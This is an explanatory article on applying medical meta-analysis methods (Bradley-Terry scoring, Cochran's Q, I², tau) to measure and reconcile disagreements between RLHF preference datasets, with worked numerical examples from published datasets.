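# Meta-analytic methods for reconciling preference datasets that disagree

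## What preference datasets, reward models and meta-analysis are

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label that records which response a rater preferred. AI developers use these datasets to train reward models, which give a response a numerical score for how much people are likely to prefer it. They then use the scores to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers often train one reward model on several datasets at once, and the raters for different datasets can favour opposite things.

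Medicine has long had a similar problem. Trials of the same treatment give different results, and researchers have to decide whether to average them, discount some or keep them separate. Meta-analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with this.

### From one comparison to a reward model

PRISM is a dataset of conversations between people and many different language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses one of its comparisons as a running example. In it, a person asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that it is good to check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

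The record contains only a prompt, two responses and a label, with no reason for the choice. The rater may have wanted the right name, a full sentence or the advice to check. The label is also purely relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response only has to beat the alternatives shown, even if all of them are wrong. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers one response, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

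To turn many such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its assumption is that the log-odds of preferring response A to response B (the natural logarithm of the probability of preferring A divided by the probability of preferring B) equal the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). Put as a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

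The training loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

If a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked that answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the Zuma answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

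In a simple special case, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as its length or politeness. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley-Terry model then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If politeness has a weight of 0.4 and two responses differ only in politeness, the polite one wins with odds of exp(0.4), about 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time.

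Suppose that raters in one dataset choose the polite response 60% of the time, and raters in another dataset of the same size choose it 40% of the time. In the pooled data, the polite response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting weight on politeness is zero unless the prompts reveal which dataset a comparison came from. The resulting reward model treats politeness as irrelevant, although it matters to both groups. The loss does not expose this error because it has no term for who the rater was. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes correcting reward models rater by rater, describes the same problem among individuals, where naive pooling fits an average rater who matches no actual one.

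### Three choices behind every dataset

Teams combine datasets partly because new ones are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of human preference data at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and says many newcomers use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often dependent on language models as judges.

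A useful way to see how two datasets can differ comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who analysed seven widely used ones. They write the probability of a record as a product of three terms:

P(prompt) × P(two responses, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and responses)

Dataset builders make a choice for each term, and changing any one choice can change what a reward model learns.

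Preference datasets differ most visibly in their prompts. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, whereas visitors to LMArena, a public website for comparing models, ask whatever they like. A third dataset uses Reddit posts as prompts, users' comments as responses, and upvotes in place of labels.

The choice of candidate responses limits what a dataset can measure, because raters can only show a preference about something that varies within a pair. Raters for PRISM and for a newer dataset, Community Alignment, were given the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, sampled with a good deal of randomness, while Community Alignment's all came from a single model, which was asked for four candidates expressing "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that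 PRISM's pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. The Community Alignment pairs differed in content, for example practical steps against advice about mindset. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the labels can't show which kind the raters prefer or whether they have a preference.

Datasets also differ in who labelled them and under what instructions, but disagreements between datasets may have other causes. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower than their rivals, after adjusting for length. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found it more likely that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked than that the raters were hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist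 or left-leaning.

### Combining separate studies

Karl Pearson pooled several studies of typhoid inoculation in 1904, and Gene Glass coined the word "meta-analysis" in 1976. The version most relevant here dates to 1986, when Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird set out a random-effects method for clinical trials that allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial.

A meta-analyst reduces each study to two numbers. The effect estimate is the study's answer to the common question, such as how much a drug changes the risk of a heart attack. The standard error is the uncertainty that the estimate carries because the study had a finite number of patients. Other things equal, four times as many patients halve it. The simplest way to combine the studies gives each one a weight of one over its squared standard error:

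pooled estimate = sum of (estimate × weight) / sum of weights

The standard error of the pooled estimate is one over the square root of the summed weights, so it is smaller than that of any single study.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, uses a toy example of seven trials on coffee and headaches in its teaching material *Introduction to meta analysis*. In the trial with the most weight, 19 of 68 people on caffeinated coffee had a headache, against 9 of 64 on decaffeinated, so the risk was about twice as high with caffeine. In the smallest trial, the figures were 3 of 15 and 1 of 17, a risk 3.4 times as high. The smallest trial's standard error is three times as large on the logarithm of the risk ratio, the scale on which analysts pool such results. It therefore gets one ninth as much weight, 2.9% of the total against 26.4%. Pooling all seven trials gives a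 risk ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.0.

One of the seven trials had the opposite result, with headaches in 2 of 31 people on caffeine and 10 of 34 without it. With only 65 people, this could be due to chance, which statisticians call sampling error. Or caffeine may have had a different effect in that trial, perhaps because the participants were heavy coffee drinkers who suffered without it. Each study's estimate is the sum of the true effect in that study and its sampling error. Using larger studies reduces the sampling error but not the differences between the true effects.

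The carry-over to preference data is fairly direct:

| Medical meta-analysis | Preference data |
|---|---|
| A study | A preference dataset |
| A patient | A comparison between two responses |
| The patient's outcome | The label |
| Treatment against control | A response with more of some feature against one with less |
| The treatment effect | The change in the log-odds of winning that goes with the feature |
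| Sampling error from a limited number of patients | Sampling error from a limited number of comparisons |

The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect. Doctors in a trial assign treatments at random, but politeness is not randomly assigned to responses, so polite responses may also be longer or better informed. Movva and colleagues accept that their feature effects are correlations, and add that a reward model can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal. The comparisons, which correspond to patients, are also not independent, since one rater may supply hundreds of them.

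*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which personality traits raters reward, scores how strongly raters favoured each trait in three datasets, with positive scores for traits they liked. Politeness scored 0.14 in a dataset called MultiPref (interval 0.13 to 0.15), 0.15 in PRISM (0.13 to 0.17) and 0.01 in arena data (−0.01 to 0.02). The widths of these intervals imply weights of about 59% for MultiPref, 15% for PRISM and 26% for the arena data, which give a pooled score of 0.107 (0.100 to 0.115). This estimate is very precise, but it lies outside all three datasets' intervals. The arithmetic is correct, but the method wrongly assumes that all three datasets estimate one true effect. Politeness is an unfavourable case, since most of the traits had similar strength across the three datasets.

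### Chance, error and real differences

Two preference datasets may disagree because of chance, a fault in one of them, or a real difference in what people want. Collecting more data reduces disagreement caused by chance. A faulty dataset needs repair or removal, and a real difference is information that a developer may want to keep.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check, because the standard errors show how large a gap it can plausibly produce. It is enough to explain the gap between 0.14 and 0.15 on politeness, but nowhere near enough to explain the gap between either figure and 0.01.

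Careless clicking by annotators pulls every effect in a preference dataset towards zero. A processing script that swaps the winner and the loser reverses every effect, and collecting more data does not help, because a million swapped comparisons give the wrong sign with a tiny standard error. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) looked for bad labels by running an independent reward model over public preference datasets and checking whether the chosen response also received the higher score. In some pairs it did not, which suggests that some choices were arbitrary or fell between nearly identical responses. This check is a reasonable way to find pairs to review, but it cannot show on its own that a label is wrong, since the reward model was also trained on somebody's preferences.

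The seven datasets that Movva and colleagues compared also show real differences. Flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The datasets conflict more sharply over refusals. On LMArena, responses that refuse the user's request have a win rate 31 points lower, whereas in HH-RLHF, responses that engage with violent or illegal requests have a win rate 14 points lower.

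The LMArena votes against refusals may be real preferences or errors. Movva and colleagues call them misaligned. They reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the result. It reached 46.2% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, where the base model scored 8.9% and guessing would give 25%. But the voters presumably meant what they clicked. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles a rater's label can have. It can extend the designers' own judgment, serve as evidence about some question, or exercise the rater's own authority over how the system should behave. The LMArena votes are errors if the labels extend the judgment of designers who want refusals, but not if raters have authority, and statistics can't settle which role the labels have.

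Labels also have limits as evidence about even a single question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers anonymous raters who must choose between two responses, A and B, and whose votes split evenly. The raters may all be wavering and likely to answer differently tomorrow, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or all may think the responses equally good and choose at random because they can't record a tie. These three populations produce identical data, and the paper proves that collecting more labels of the same kind can't distinguish them.

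Asking the same person twice helps distinguish a firmly divided population from one whose raters waver. In the firmly divided population, two different raters contradict each other half the time, but no rater contradicts herself. Waverers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. A tie button also reveals which raters would otherwise choose at random. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data, but the result follows from algebra alone. Few datasets contain the necessary records. Of the seven that Movva and colleagues analyzed, only Community Alignment had enough labels per rater to study how individuals differ.

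In that dataset they did run a meta-analysis, treating each rater as a study. They estimated each rater's preference for prose over bulleted lists and pooled the estimates. The average rater preferred lists, with an effect of −0.37 for prose on the log-odds scale, but the standard deviation between raters was 0.42, and by the model's estimate 18% of raters preferred prose. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) also uses DerSimonian and Laird's method, but to combine the effects of fine-tuning across different language models.

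Explicit meta-analysis of preference data is recent and rare, and neither of these examples treats whole preference datasets as the studies. Liu and colleagues list whether to estimate preferences for an average, a subgroup or an individual as one of the field's open problems, and they suggest random-effects models of paired comparisons as one connection to make. The statistical methods for meta-analysis are decades old and well understood in medicine, but much less is known about how they behave on preference datasets.

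## Defining the quantity and estimating it in each dataset

Medical meta-analysts write a protocol before they look at any results. In it, they specify which patients, treatments and outcomes they are interested in, and which trials they will accept as evidence. A protocol for preference data has to define whose preferences the reward model should reproduce, on which prompts, and which datasets are evidence of those preferences.

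### The target and the eligible datasets

A company building an assistant to give English-speaking adults everyday advice might define its target as those users' preferences on prompts with no single correct answer, with each user counting equally. It could also choose a different weighting. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports how strongly a trained model favoured the responses that raters had chosen, averaged once with equal weight for every comparison and once with equal weight for every education group. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, the model tended to do worst on the groups with the fewest comparisons, and these groups barely affect the first average. The first average suits a company that cares about the typical conversation, and the second suits one that wants to serve all groups equally.

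The quantity being estimated determines which datasets are eligible. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, derives its labels from GPT-4's ratings, so it is at best indirect evidence about what any group of people wants. Reddit votes come from people, but they also depend on a comment's visibility and posting time. A strict protocol would exclude both datasets, while a looser one would include them and record the source of the labels as a moderator, a property that may explain why effects differ.

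A preference dataset's size is a poor guide to how useful it is for training reward models. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on growing samples of four datasets. On an outside benchmark, a model trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and adding data sometimes made results worse.

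Filters are eligibility rules too, and each one narrows the population that the results describe, although papers tend to put them in an appendix. Movva and colleagues dropped non-English prompts, conversations of more than 2,048 tokens, and questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. From Reddit they kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) kept only the 18,319 of 33,000 conversations that were in English, single-turn and without ties.

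Fixing these choices in advance helps keep the results from influencing them. Otherwise, a team might learn that LMArena voters punish refusals and only then decide to exclude votes from anonymous website visitors. Even if the rule is a good one, the team has in effect picked its answer. A team can't realistically be unaware of all the results when others have already published analyses of the same datasets, but a dated protocol at least lets readers see what the team changed afterwards.

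Sometimes no dataset samples the target. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, entered a joke-writing competition with human judges. They had planned to learn the judges' taste from a trial phase, but the competition's workflow did not allow it. As a proxy, they used 2,543 comparisons from their own website, Humor Arena, and picked their entries with a model of those preferences. They came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. These results suggest the proxy was adequate, though they also depended on the quality of the candidate jokes.

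### Three candidate measures

The next step is to choose a quantity that every eligible dataset can supply. One option is to train a reward model on one dataset and test how often it predicts the labels in another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, provide such figures for three datasets about harmlessness. These are the accuracies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's own labels:

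| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Oddly, in the middle column, the model trained on RAIL predicts the PKU-SafeRLHF labels better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF does. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how easy the test dataset is and how good the training data are, and only partly on whether the two sets of raters have the same preferences.

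Transfer can also be lopsided. In Tikhonov and Ivanov's work, a model of Reddit's taste in jokes predicted the choices of paid assessors 52% of the time, barely above chance, while a model of the assessors' taste predicted Reddit's choices 72% of the time. A figure like 52% is hard to interpret because the two groups' tastes may be unrelated, or the groups may agree about wordplay and disagree about dark humour. Le and colleagues also caution that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so one can't tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. Cross-dataset accuracy is an easy way to detect that something differs, but it can't sensibly be pooled.

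Another option is to have both groups of raters label the same pairs. This holds the prompts and responses fixed, so any difference must come from the raters, their instructions or chance. It is the cleanest of the three comparisons, but it usually means paying for new labels, because separately collected datasets rarely contain the same pairs.

Raw agreement is also easy to misread. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) tested AI judges that agreed on 78% of comparisons, which sounds high. But their average Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.39:

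kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two averages imply a chance agreement of roughly 64%. Judges would agree that often by chance if each picked the same side about three quarters of the time, for instance because one of the two models is usually better. Agreement also has a ceiling below 100%. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who labelled the quality of responses to general instructions agreed 73% of the time. If raters from two different datasets also agree 73% of the time, there may be no disagreement between the datasets to explain.

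The remaining option is the effect of a response feature, such as politeness, on the response's chance of winning. It gives each dataset one number with a sign and a standard error, as meta-analysis requires. But it covers only the features somebody thought to measure, a problem Movva and colleagues set out to solve.

### Finding the features

Their method has three steps. First, they convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. People can't interpret this difference directly, so they then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to compress each difference into 32 numbers and approximately reconstruct the original from them. Only about four of the 32 are non-zero for a typical pair, so each number tends to represent a single recognisable feature on which responses differ. A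 positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does.

They train a separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset. The sparsity seems to matter. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features had a description that passed the check below, compared with 4.9 when they used principal components, a standard way of compressing data.

The second step is to name the features. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in a phrase such as "refuses user's request". It does this five times with different examples. A second model then reads 300 other pairs for each description and marks which response fits it better: +1 for A, −1 for B, 0 for neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the description with the highest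 fidelity, and drop the feature if that fidelity isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

This threshold is fairly low. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 passes, and the average fidelity was 0.33. A label like "refuses user's request" is therefore only a rough guide to what the feature measures, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a label.

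The third step is a logistic regression of the label on the feature:

log-odds(A preferred) = α + β × feature + γ × (words in A − words in B)

The coefficient β is the effect estimate. The last term controls for length, because raters in many datasets favour longer responses, and without it the method mostly finds proxies for length. But if raters like detail, which takes words, the control removes part of a genuine preference. Including the term and omitting it are both defensible, but the analyst has to make the same choice in every dataset, or the estimates will measure different quantities.

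Movva and colleagues mostly report effects as changes in win rate, which are easy to convert to log-odds. For example, they report a 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena. If the win rates of the refusing and non-refusing responses add up to 100%, the refusing response wins 34.5% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.64.

One measure of how much such features capture is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.67 and a full reward model 0.77. On LMArena the features came close to the reward model, but on HH-RLHF they reached only 0.59 compared with the reward model's 0.79, so the named features miss most of what those raters rewarded. A more reassuring test compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment raters had written for their choices, which the method never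 saw. At least one of a pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

Vodrahalli and colleagues showed GPT-4o each comparison, including which response had won, and asked it to list the preferences that could explain the choice. They grouped and filtered the resulting 4,469 distinct preferences into 21 categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and conciseness. These categories are easier to read than autoencoder features. But because GPT-4o was given the winner and asked to explain why it won, the list mixes up how the responses differed with what the raters liked. Movva and colleagues don't use the raters' choices until their third step.

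### Measurable and expressed preferences

They use that separation to distinguish a dataset's *measurable preferences* from its *expressed preferences*. Measurable preferences are the features that vary between the two responses in its pairs, regardless of which response the raters chose. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the choice. A developer can list the measurable preferences before paying for any labels, and so find out early if a planned dataset can't answer the question.

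A dataset provides no estimate of the weight on a feature that never varies within pairs. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness is always multiplied by a difference of zero, so a weight of 5 fits the labels exactly as well as a weight of −5. The correct entry for that dataset is "missing" rather than zero, because zero would mean that raters are indifferent to politeness, and they never compared responses that differed in it.

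The precision of the estimate depends on how many pairs differ in the feature. When raters are split fairly evenly, the standard error of the log-odds is about 2 divided by the square root of that number. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.03 if the feature differs in half of them. If it differs in only 5%, the standard error is 0.09, and the dataset gets a tenth of the weight. Movva and colleagues leave a dataset out of the comparison for any feature that occurs in fewer than 5% of its pairs.

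Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features can't be compared directly. "Refuses user's request" in one dataset and "won't express personal opinions" in another are different variables. Movva and colleagues therefore chose a dozen features general enough to occur in several datasets, and had one AI judge, GPT-5-mini, mark 10,000 random pairs from each dataset as +1, −1 or 0 on each feature. They then ran the same regression on every dataset, again controlling for length. The results often conflicted, but they are comparable because the same judge applied the same definitions to every dataset.

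There are two reasons for caution. First, the judge's mistakes usually weaken an effect, because they put some pairs in the wrong category. If the judge classifies chatbot prose more accurately than Reddit banter, effects on Reddit will look too small. Second, the dozen features were chosen because they seemed interesting and worth further study, so they are not a random sample of preferences. A team that wants to know how much its datasets disagree in general should list its features in the protocol.

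### Order, ties and repeated raters

Many preference files list the chosen response first. If an analyst calls the first response A, then A wins every comparison, and the regression can fit all the labels with its intercept α without using the features. Movva and colleagues therefore swap A and B at random.

Some raters favour whichever response comes first. This does little harm if the website shuffled the order, but if one language model's response always came first, the habit will look like a preference for that model's style.

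The order of the responses also affects AI judges. *Language Model Council* (2024) tested for this by giving each judge the same pair ten times in each order, with slight changes of wording and with or without the option of a tie. A precaution that needs fewer queries is to ask twice, once in each order, and record 0 when the answers conflict.

Ties deserve more thought than they usually get. Movva and colleagues use them to find features but leave them out of the regression, and Tikhonov and Ivanov also discard them. Suppose raters choose the polite response 60 times, choose the other response 40 times, and call 45 pairs a tie. Ties are then 31% of the comparisons, the same share that Xing (2026) found in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* for 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). If the analyst drops the ties, the effect of politeness is ln(60/40) = 0.41. If the same people had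 used a website without a tie button and chosen at random for those 45 pairs, the expected counts would be 82.5 and 62.5, and the effect would be 0.28. The preference would seem about a third weaker even though the raters were identical. Counting each tie as half a win for each response makes the two datasets match, provided that people who can't record a tie do choose at random.

Finally, the standard error should account for the number of raters as well as the number of labels. The usual formula treats 10,000 labels as independent, which gives a standard error of 0.02 for a feature that differs in every pair. If only 100 people supplied those labels, and they differ as much as Community Alignment's raters did over prose and lists (a standard deviation of 0.42), the differences between them alone contribute a standard error of 0.42/√100 = 0.042, however many labels each person provides.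 Combining the two sources of error gives about 0.047, so in an inverse-variance average the dataset should get less than a fifth of the weight that the usual formula would give it.

Clustered standard errors deal with this. The analyst sums the regression errors within each rater before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction reinforce each other. Alternatively, the analyst can use the bootstrap, which means drawing whole raters at random with replacement, refitting the regression, repeating this many times, and measuring how much the estimates vary. Prompts can cause the same problem, since several pairs often come from one prompt and may share a response. If a dataset has no rater identifiers, clustering by prompt or conversation helps, but the standard error will probably still be too small.

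### Noise and the size of an effect

Even with all of this done, the estimates may not be on the same scale. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater perceives the difference between two scores with a certain amount of random noise. Adding a noise level s to the formula gives:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / s))

When the noise scale s is 1, a score difference of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time. If s doubles, the better response wins 62% of the time. Nobody observes s, so the analyst's software sets it to 1 and estimates a score difference of 0.5 from the noisier labels. Every coefficient in the dataset shrinks by the same factor, which makes hurried raters look like raters with weak preferences. Xing proves more generally that labels alone, however many there are, let one estimate only the product of the preference and the rater's attention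 to it.

People differ a great deal in this respect. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer, so participants' differences can't be a matter of taste. The coefficient on the true gap varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. At the smallest gap, a participant with the lowest coefficient would be right about 61% of the time, and one with the highest about 94%. Judging essays is a different task, but there is little reason to expect hurried and careful annotators to differ less on it.

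Differences in how pairs are selected have a similar effect. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) notes that annotators make more errors when their preference is slight. Movva and colleagues keep only the best and worst of the four responses ranked in PRISM, and only the Reddit pairs with a clear gap in votes. Both choices leave out close calls, so they will tend to make the coefficients larger in both datasets.

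Variables omitted from the regression also affect the coefficients. In simulations, *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) found that leaving out a variable unrelated to the others shrank all the remaining coefficients by roughly the same proportion. It also notes that, in a simple two-way choice, changes in predicted probability are more stable than coefficients, which is a good reason to report win rates alongside log-odds when two analyses use different controls. Reporting win rates doesn't correct for noisy raters, whose win rates really are closer to 50%.

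Statisticians have known about this problem for a long time. *Tree-Structured Scale Effects in Binary and Ordinal Regression* (2019) cites a 1999 example about promotion from assistant to associate professor, in which the estimated effects differ between groups when the analyst wrongly assumes equal noise in each. Published papers still make this mistake, and Davis, Burton and Kragt list some of them in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*.

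One remedy is to look at several features together. Suppose the effects of formatting, politeness and jokes are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2 in one dataset, and 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 in another. Noise alone explains this difference, since every effect has halved. If the second dataset shows 0.4, 0.2 and +0.1 instead, noise can't explain the change in the effect of jokes.

Researchers who study consumer choice have formal versions of this comparison. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* includes both a factor that scales all of a person's coefficients together and separate variation in each coefficient. For reward models, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates the scores and each rater's consistency jointly. All such methods need an initial assumption, for example that two datasets share their true preferences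 on at least some features. If those preferences differ too, the estimated noise level will be wrong.

Extra measurements, such as response times, may work better. In the experiment with the bars, participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. The response time therefore gave some information about the size of the gap, while a single choice gave almost none. Annotation platforms could release response times, which would help separate near-ties from differences the rater failed to notice.

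Signs are more robust than sizes. Suppose that a random fraction e of the labels is wrong. The win rate then moves towards 50% according to:

observed win rate − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 50%)

As long as e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive and the effect keeps its direction. With a true win rate of 73% and one label in five wrong, the observed rate is 64%, and the log-odds fall from 1.0 to 0.57. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained reward models when they flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, and their predicted probabilities clustered around 50% instead of reversing.

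Random carelessness does not explain why politeness would have a clearly positive effect in one dataset and a clearly negative one in another. The remaining explanations are reversed labels, real disagreement, or responses in which politeness is correlated with different features. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes rater models that allow for reversal by giving each person a trust parameter, which is near zero for someone who clicks at random and negative for someone who consistently picks the worse response. But flipping the sign of every score and every trust parameter leaves the predictions unchanged, so a fitted model can show only that two raters oppose each other. Identifying which one is reversed requires outside knowledge, such as a few pairs with an undisputed answer.

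The argument about signs assumes that errors are equally common in all comparisons, and it can fail when they aren't. Xing gives a counterexample with three responses whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer the best response to each of the others 52.5% of the time, and the middle one to the worst 62% of the time, perhaps because that last difference is easy to spot. The majority is correct in every comparison, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27, 0.33 and 0, which rank the middle response first.

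Real data may contain some of this. Xing tested whether any single set of scores could explain the Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models, and rejected that hypothesis at the 1% level. But the misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of it was sampling noise. Mixing different prompts and voters could also have produced the misfit.

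## Measuring how much the datasets disagree

In an invented example, a team has estimated the effect of an informal tone on the log-odds of winning in five datasets. The standard errors correspond to about 1,100 to 10,000 pairs per dataset in which one response is more informal than the other.

| Dataset | Effect | Standard error | Win rate of the informal response | Weight in the common-effect average | Contribution to Q |
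|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 0.02 | 57% | 41% | 141 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.025 | 48% | 26% | 42 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.03 | 45% | 18% | 77 |
| D | −0.40 | 0.06 | 40% | 5% | 59 |
| E | +0.20 | 0.04 | 55% | 10% | 12 |

The common-effect model, which assumes that all five datasets share one true effect, gives a pooled estimate of +0.06 with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.09. No dataset's estimate is within 0.13 of the pooled one. Raters clearly like informality in two datasets and clearly dislike it in the other three, but someone who saw only the pooled result would conclude that raters have a slight but well-established liking for it.

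### Q, I squared and tau

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances between the estimates and the pooled estimate, with each distance measured in standard errors:

Q = sum of w × (estimate − pooled estimate)², where w = 1 / (standard error)²

If k datasets share one true effect, Q averages k − 1, its degrees of freedom. With five datasets the average is 4, and chance alone pushes Q above 9.5 only one time in twenty. In the example Q is about 331, so chance does not plausibly explain the disagreement. Dataset A contributes the most to Q, partly because it is so precise. Dataset D is almost twice as far from the pooled estimate but contributes less than half as much as A.

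I squared is the share of the observed variation that is not due to sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

This is 327/331, or 98.8%. If Q is smaller than k − 1, analysts set I² to zero.

Neither number is in units of log-odds, so neither gives the size of the disagreement. For that, the team needs the between-dataset variance, tau squared. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis*, give the expected value of Q when the true effects differ:

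expected Q = (k − 1) + tau² × (sum of w − sum of w² / sum of w)

DerSimonian and Laird's method sets this equal to the observed Q and solves for tau squared:

tau² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (sum of w − sum of w² / sum of w)

A negative result again counts as zero. In the example, tau² is 327/4,394 = 0.074, so tau is about 0.27. The true effects typically differ from their average by about that much, or roughly 7 percentage points of win rate when raters are evenly split.

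The team can use Q to judge whether chance could explain the disagreement, I² to estimate what share of the observed disagreement is real, and tau to estimate how large the real disagreement is.

### Why tau is the figure to read

For datasets of similar size, I² is approximately

I² ≈ tau² / (tau² + s²)

where s is the typical standard error. Collecting more comparisons shrinks s but leaves tau where it was. I² therefore approaches 100% in any set of large datasets, however small tau is, unless the true effects are exactly equal.

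Suppose five other datasets give effects of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, each from a million pairs, with standard errors of 0.002. For practical purposes these datasets agree, since the informal response wins between 57% and 58% of the time in all of them. But Q is 250 and I² is 98.4%, almost the same as in the first example. Tau is much smaller, at 0.016 instead of 0.27.

Conversely, if the original five estimates had come from a hundredth as many comparisons, every standard error would be ten times as large. Q would be 3.3, which is less than its 4 degrees of freedom, so I² and the estimate of tau would both be zero. The datasets would be too small to reveal a disagreement, so these zeros would not show that the raters agree.

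For preference datasets with thousands of comparisons, I² is close to useless for describing how much raters disagree, because it rises with study size even when tau stays the same. Researchers in other fields mostly work with small studies and base their sense of a high I² on those. Hönekopp and Linden (2022), in *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world*, simulated meta-analyses with study sizes typical of psychology, where the median study had 100 participants. A tau of 0.11, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, gave an average I² of 32%. With 10,000 participants in each study, the same tau would give about 97%. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, advise against labeling I² values as low, medium or high.

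*Feedback Forensics* reports politeness scores of 0.14, 0.15 and 0.01 in three datasets. The published intervals imply a Q of roughly 220 on 2 degrees of freedom and an I² of 99%. Tau, which is on the same scale as the scores, is about 0.08, and the average score is about 0.1. The datasets therefore differ by nearly as much as the typical effect, which I² does not show.

Tau is also fairly robust to the mistake, discussed earlier, of treating many labels from one rater as independent. This mistake understates the standard errors and inflates Q. If the correct standard errors in the first example were all twice as large, Q would fall from 331 to 83, but tau would fall only from 0.273 to 0.268. The mistake matters more when tau is about as small as the standard errors, because differences between individual raters can then look like a disagreement between datasets.

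### Estimating tau from a handful of datasets

When the datasets are large, sampling error adds little to the spread of the estimates, so tau is close to their ordinary standard deviation. With only five datasets, that standard deviation is imprecise. Labelling more comparisons in the same five datasets hardly helps, because the precision then depends mainly on the number of datasets.

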